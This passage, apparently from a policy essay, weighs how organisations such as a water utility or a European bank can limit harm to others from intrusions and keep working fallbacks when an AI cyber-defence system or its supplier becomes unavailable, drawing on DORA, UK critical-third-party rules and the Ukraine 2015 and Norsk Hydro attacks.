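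The answer depends on how an intrusion at the utility harms other people. Suppose each intrusion costs them $3 million on average, half because it spreads to the contractor and the other utilities the contractor serves, and half because it interrupts the water supply. As before, the yearly chance of an intrusion is 5% without AI defence and 3% with it. Suppose also that physical safeguards would cut the harm from interruptions from $1.5 million to $500,000.

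| What the utility does | Yearly chance of an intrusion | Harm to others per intrusion | Expected harm to others per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains and keeps the contractor's login | 5% | $3 million | $150,000 |
| Adopts AI and keeps the login | 3% | $3 million | $90,000 |
| Abstains and removes the login | 5% | $1.5 million | $75,000 |
| Abstains, removes the login and adds physical safeguards | 5% | $500,000 | $25,000 |
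| Adopts AI, removes the login and adds physical safeguards | 3% | $500,000 | $15,000 |

On these figures, an Abstainer that isolates itself from its contractor poses less risk to others than an adopter that stays connected. The critic is right that refusing AI imposes a cost on other people, but that cost falls from $60,000 a year to $10,000 once the utility takes the other two steps. A rule that required AI but ignored connections would leave $90,000 of harm in place.

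**Isolation** works when the organisation can do its job without the connection. The contractor could visit in person, or the technicians could open its login for an hour at a time. If this meant two extra visits a month at $500 each, it would cost $12,000 a year and remove $75,000 of expected harm to others. It would probably also lower the utility's own risk, because the login was one way for attackers to get in. US and Australian agencies published guidance in July 2026 on a more drastic step, cutting a plant off from outside networks during a crisis. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* advises utilities to map every connection first, remove any dependence on the office network that would make the plan fail, and test the plan in stages. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* says CISA wants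 operators to assume intruders already have some access to the control network.

Some utilities can't isolate themselves. Corman warns that some newer systems don't work without an internet connection and that others may have no manual controls. A single forgotten modem can also make isolation fail.

Isolating a water utility doesn't help its customers if the pumps stop. Corman says most hospitals have to close and evacuate within two to four hours of losing water, or within an hour if they lose air conditioning in peak summer heat. His project, UnDisruptable27, helps utilities in hospital towns install safeguards that an intruder can't switch off remotely. For example, an attacker who opens and closes valves quickly can create a pressure wave that bursts a main, but a mechanical pressure arrestor limits the wave whatever the controller does. The project plans about a dozen pilots, so it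 can show that the safeguards are practical but not yet how much harm they prevent.

**Disclosure** helps partners who can act on what they learn. The utility could tell the contractor how many minutes it needs to cut off a stolen login and on which nights nobody is watching. The contractor could then use separate passwords and a separate laptop for the utility, or decline the work. The hospital could store more water. Disclosure does little for households, who can't switch suppliers, and a public announcement would mainly inform attackers, so the utility should tell its partners privately.

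**Payment** suits any remaining harm that money can make up for, if the victims are identifiable and the utility can pay. The utility could buy insurance that compensates the contractor and local businesses after an intrusion. It could also pay in advance, for example by spending $10,000 a year on the hospital's water storage, the same amount as the extra harm its refusal causes in the table. Paying in advance is better for the hospital, because money paid afterwards can't make up for a patient's death during a longer ambulance ride.

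Charging utilities that abstain because they can't afford AI would take money from repairs that would make everyone safer, so the public should pay for their safeguards. A charge on AI refusal would also miss adopters with open connections, whose neighbours bear more risk in the table than those of an isolated Abstainer. A fairer charge would depend on the harm an intrusion could do to others.

The contractor is in a harder position if it is the one that does not use AI. It earns its living through its logins to dozens of utilities, so it can't remove them all, and a breach could reach more customers than it could compensate. Disclosure would let the utilities leave, but the households they serve would have no say. For such an organisation, a strict outcome-based standard seems justified even if only AI can meet it. The contractor could still refuse AI, but it would have to give up the standing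 logins and do the work on site.

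## Keeping the ability to leave

An organisation that adopts AI defence may have to do without it later, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026 when the US government suspended access to the company's strongest models. Other adopters may regret the purchase. Both need a fallback, a tested way to keep operating when an AI system or its supplier is unavailable. Some of the most detailed legal duties to prepare one apply to European banks and other financial firms.

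### What a European bank must write down

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It covers all outside computing services that financial firms use. As Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap*, this includes AI that supports a financial service.

Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for such services and mark the ones that support critical or important functions. Before signing a contract that supports one of these functions, it must consider how easily it could replace the supplier, whether it already depends on the same supplier elsewhere, and what risks the supplier's subcontractors bring.

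For critical or important functions, the firm also needs an exit plan that lets it end the contract without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its service to clients. The plan must list alternatives and set out how the firm would move its data to another supplier or bring the work in-house. The firm must test the plan and review it periodically. The contract must require the supplier to return data in an accessible format and to keep providing the service during a transition period.

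Suppose a bank uses AI to read its logs and suspend suspicious accounts. Under a serious exit plan, the bank would export its alert history, list of exceptions and procedures, then show that the replacement catches a set of sample intrusions. Moving these records and testing a replacement make it expensive to change supplier, so if the bank plans for both when it signs the contract, it can reduce lock-in from the start.

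The transition period offers weaker protection for AI than for most software. A contract can't oblige an American supplier to keep serving a European bank if an export control directive forbids it. Anthropic also reserves the right to withdraw its least restricted cyber models from vetted users, which is hard to reconcile with a guaranteed transition. A European bank would have to negotiate different terms or avoid using those models for critical functions.

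DORA also helps a bank leave its AI supplier more than it helps the bank leave AI. The bank may bring the work in-house, and DORA doesn't stop it from using fixed rules there. But the exit must not limit the bank's compliance with other requirements, so if it can pass its supervisor's tests only with AI, its exit plan has to move the work to another AI supplier.

### Which suppliers regulators supervise

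A regulator who collects the registers can also see which suppliers the whole sector depends on. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the three EU financial authorities did this. They gathered the registers, assessed how important and how replaceable each supplier was, and let the suppliers they picked respond.

In November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg among them. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* adds Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. An overseer can demand information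 from these suppliers, inspect them, issue recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties.

No specialist AI developer is on the list, so the EU does not directly supervise Anthropic or OpenAI in this way. Google is a partial exception because its cloud business, which is on the list, sells Google's own models. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December expected specialist developers to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. DORA lets a supplier apply for designation and gives the authorities six months to decide, so a developer that applied now would have an answer by June 2027.

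It is unclear how much designation would help. A designated supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within a year, or EU financial firms can no longer use it. But Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over the cloud providers could be limited. A European subsidiary also couldn't overrule a directive from Washington.

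Britain has a similar regime under a 2023 law. The Treasury designates "critical third parties", which the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee jointly. The regulators can gather information, assess a supplier's resilience, and make and enforce rules for it, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The first four designations, of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the Treasury added five more on 17 November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

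None of the providers on the UK's July list is a specialist AI developer. Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers. The committee welcomed the July list but noted that the government may need to add specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The Treasury intends to designate "only a small number" of suppliers, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*.

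British financial firms already depend heavily on outside AI. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to these firms. That figure covers every use of AI, so it doesn't show how many firms rely on outside models for security.

Designation would let regulators see how many banks would lose their monitoring if one model failed, which no single bank can see. It would not give those banks a fallback. In both regimes, firms stay responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers.

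### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that firms have been preparing for the wrong kind of AI failure. Rules such as the EU's AI Act cover whether a system is accurate, fair and properly documented, while resilience rules cover whether a service keeps running when something it depends on stops. A bank can satisfy the first set of rules and still have no way to carry on without its model. Different departments usually handle the two sets of rules, so the model may never appear in the resilience team's records.

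British resilience rules require firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, meaning the most disruption it can suffer. Firms usually express this as a length of time, which works for a crash, but an AI model can get worse while still answering promptly. Shelby calls this silent degradation and wants firms to decide in advance how many wrong answers count as a failure.

Suppose the supplier updates the water utility's AI monitor, and the new version catches 60% of intrusions instead of 90%. To detect this, the technicians could stage ten harmless fake intrusions each month and switch to their fallback whenever the monitor catches six or fewer. A monitor that still catches 90% would fail this test in about 1% of months, while the degraded one would fail in 62%. Two months of testing would have an 85% chance of exposing the degraded monitor.

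Shelby sorts AI systems by what happens when they are lost. A firm can swap a "substitutable" system for another, and it can replace a "degradable" one with a manual process or fixed rules for a while. If it loses an "irreducible" one, the service fails. In his example, a bank replaces its rules for spotting suspicious payments with a learned model and then retires the rules, which makes the system irreducible without the bank deciding to. The utility would do the same if it deleted its rule about contractors who log in at night because the AI handled those cases better.

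He calls a fallback "fictional" if nobody staffs it, practises it or still knows how to do it. His examples are invented, and he has no data on how common such fallbacks are. But two cyberattacks from the previous decade show what a working one needs.

### Ukraine and Norsk Hydro

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that connected substations to the control rooms, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The control centres did not work fully again for months.

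That fallback worked because the breakers still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them. It kept the service running after the defence had failed, and it didn't require anybody to be faster than the attackers, who had been inside the companies' networks for months.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, suffered a ransomware attack in March 2019 that affected about 22,000 computers at 170 sites. The company refused to pay the ransom and restored its systems from backups. In the meantime, it ran what it could by hand, working from paper. The BBC reported that long-retired workers came back to some plants to help colleagues run the machines the old way. The smelters kept close to normal output, but production in the business that shapes aluminium into parts fell at first to roughly half its usual level. The attack cost the company about $70 million.

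Norsk Hydro was lucky to have those retired workers, and a plant that had automated twenty years earlier might have had none. Running manually was also expensive for Norsk Hydro, although it could presumably bear the loss better than a town's water utility.

The Ukrainian attack persuaded some American senators that old equipment was worth keeping. Angus King and Jim Risch introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in 2016, and Congress passed it in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill. It authorised $10 million for a two-year pilot programme. The national laboratories and energy companies that volunteered would look for new kinds of weakness and study ways to isolate the most critical systems, for example with analogue devices and physical controls that an intruder can't reach.

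The Act also called for a national strategy, which the Department of Energy published in June 2022. The strategy promotes "cyber-informed engineering", which means designing a plant so that a cyberattack cannot cause the worst physical damage. One example is the pressure arrestor, which limits the damage from a burst main whatever the controller does. But neither the Act nor the strategy required any company to install or keep a manual backup, and the idea survived mainly as advice to engineers. Nobody appears to have published a count of the companies that installed or kept one, so the Act's effect on the grid is unknown.

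### The parts of a fallback and their cost

The utility's pumps need manual controls and people who can work them, whether or not it uses AI. A fallback for the AI defence is separate and has four parts. In the table, a technician's time is assumed to cost $50 an hour.

| Part | What the utility does | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | Each of the two technicians sorts alerts without AI for two hours a week | $10,000 |
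| Rules-based containment | A technician spends a day each month updating and testing the fixed rules | $5,000 |
| Second supplier | It keeps an account, at $800 a year, with a company that rents out an open-weight model, and a technician tries it for two hours a month | $2,000 |
| Drills | Four times a year both technicians work a ten-hour shift with the AI switched off | $4,000 |
| Total | | $21,000 |

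The fixed rules should always run alongside the AI, so that they are already working when it fails. In the weekly practice, the technicians can work through real alerts and then compare their answers with the model's. A useful drill starts without warning, sometimes at night. A colleague logs in as the contractor and tries to reach the pumps, and the technicians time how long it takes to cut off the colleague's access.

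The work takes about 410 hours a year, a tenth of the two technicians' time. That is a lot for people who also look after the phones and printers, and it is what the utility is most likely to skimp on.

Whether the fallback is worth its cost depends on guesses. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the utility loses its AI for three months. Without a fallback, its intrusion risk during those months is 10% a year, because the technicians are out of practice and the rules are out of date. With a fallback, the risk is 5% a year, the same as for an Abstainer. Over three months, the fallback lowers the chance of a $4 million loss by 1.25 percentage points. That is worth $50,000 per outage, or an average of $5,000 a year given the 10% chance of an outage.

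The fallback also gives the utility bargaining power. In the earlier lock-in example, moving to a new supplier cost $40,000, so the current one could overcharge by about $13,000 a year. If a tested second supplier cut the cost of moving to $10,000, the current one could overcharge by only about $3,000, saving the utility up to $10,000 a year. Practised technicians and working rules also cut the cost of giving up AI altogether from $90,000 to $45,000. If there is a 10% chance each year that the board will want to give it up, that reduction is worth another $4,500 a year on average.

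The benefits add up to $19,500 a year, slightly less than the cost, so a board that counts only the utility's own money would reject the fallback. But in the earlier example an intrusion also costs other people $3 million, and sparing them part of that risk is worth $3,750 a year, so the utility and its partners together would gain. Small changes to the guesses would reverse either result, but some of the benefit always goes to outsiders, so organisations will tend to spend too little on fallbacks unless somebody pays or forces them to spend more. DORA requires banks to have fallbacks, but American water utilities have no equivalent rule.

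### Decay, speed and shared models

A fallback that nobody uses will stop working. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that something breaks it unnoticed, such as a changed password or a renamed field in a log. Without testing, the chance that it is broken is 46% after a year and 84% after three years. Drills every three months keep that chance below 15% if technicians fix the faults they find. People's skills fade too, as the Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI suggest. The weekly practice is therefore probably more useful than the drills, because it makes using the fallback part of ordinary work.

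A more serious objection is that attacks may have become too fast for any fallback that involves people. The utility's technician was too slow for a two-hour intrusion. This is a good reason not to rely on staff alone, but fixed rules would still act in time. They will miss some intruders who vary their methods, so the utility should also have less to defend while the AI is off. It could close the contractor's login and any other connection it can do without, and send somebody to the pumping stations instead. Its protection would be worse than usual for a few weeks, but tolerable.

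A bank can't close online banking for a few weeks. It could restrict some services, but most of what an attacker wants to reach has to stay connected. If fixed rules then stop too few intrusions, the bank's only realistic alternative to one AI system is another, perhaps from a different supplier. The Ukrainian distributors could recover by sending crews to operate breakers by hand, because electricity can flow through a substation without a computer. A bank has no equivalent because its payments are computer records.

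The second supplier may also run on the same model as the first, and a register that lists only the bank's own contracts would not show this. DORA partly deals with the problem, since firms must weigh the risks of subcontracting and regulators count indirect reliance when they designate suppliers. The utility has no such help and must ask each supplier itself. It can test the answer in a drill by blocking all traffic to the first supplier's model developer and checking whether the second product still works, but only if that product calls the model from the utility's own network. If the product calls the model from the supplier's servers, the utility has to rely on the supplier's answer.

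Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes and may run in the same data centres. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* describes a cloud outage in October 2025 that affected numerous financial firms at once. Two unrelated AI products could have failed together that day if both had rented from the affected provider. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the only remedy for a risk everyone shares is to limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. The cheapest way for a small organisation to do this is to keep the fixed rules on its own machines, where no model developer or cloud company can switch them off.
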